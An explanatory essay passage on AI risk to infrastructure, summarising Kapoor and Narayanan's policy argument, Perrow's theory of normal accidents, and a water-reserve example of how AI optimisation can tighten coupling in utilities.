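In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and list power grids among the systems with too little protection. They want governments to pay for better defences and faster recovery instead of restricting which models companies can release. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months because freely downloadable models soon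 catch up.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sceptics put much of their trust in layers of protection, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that such layers could ever be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them.

Perrow looked at how complex systems are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly, with little time or spare capacity to stop a problem from spreading. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can wait a few days because the parts are loosely coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are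 both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected small faults in them to combine occasionally into a disaster. He also warned that each added safety device can make a system more complex.

AI could make infrastructure more or less reliable. It might detect a combination of faults that an operator would miss, but it also adds a component whose behaviour is hard to predict. It can also make the parts of a system more tightly coupled by removing reserves that seem wasteful. Suppose a town uses 50 cubic metres of water an hour and normally keeps 600 in its tank, enough for 12 hours. An AI that forecasts demand well might save money by keeping only 150. If a pump then broke down, the repair crew would have three hours to fix it instead of 12.

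Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make the related argument that loss of control is an established engineering problem, citing accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Those accidents show that complex machines can behave in ways operators can't correct in time. But people later regained control, so the accidents are weaker evidence for an irreversible loss of control.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Such examples do not easily refute Perrow's theory, because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not when.

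His account of coupling is easier to test. A utility can measure, before and after it installs an AI, how long its customers would have water or power following a breakdown. If that time is shrinking, the utility can set a minimum reserve that the AI has no permission to change.
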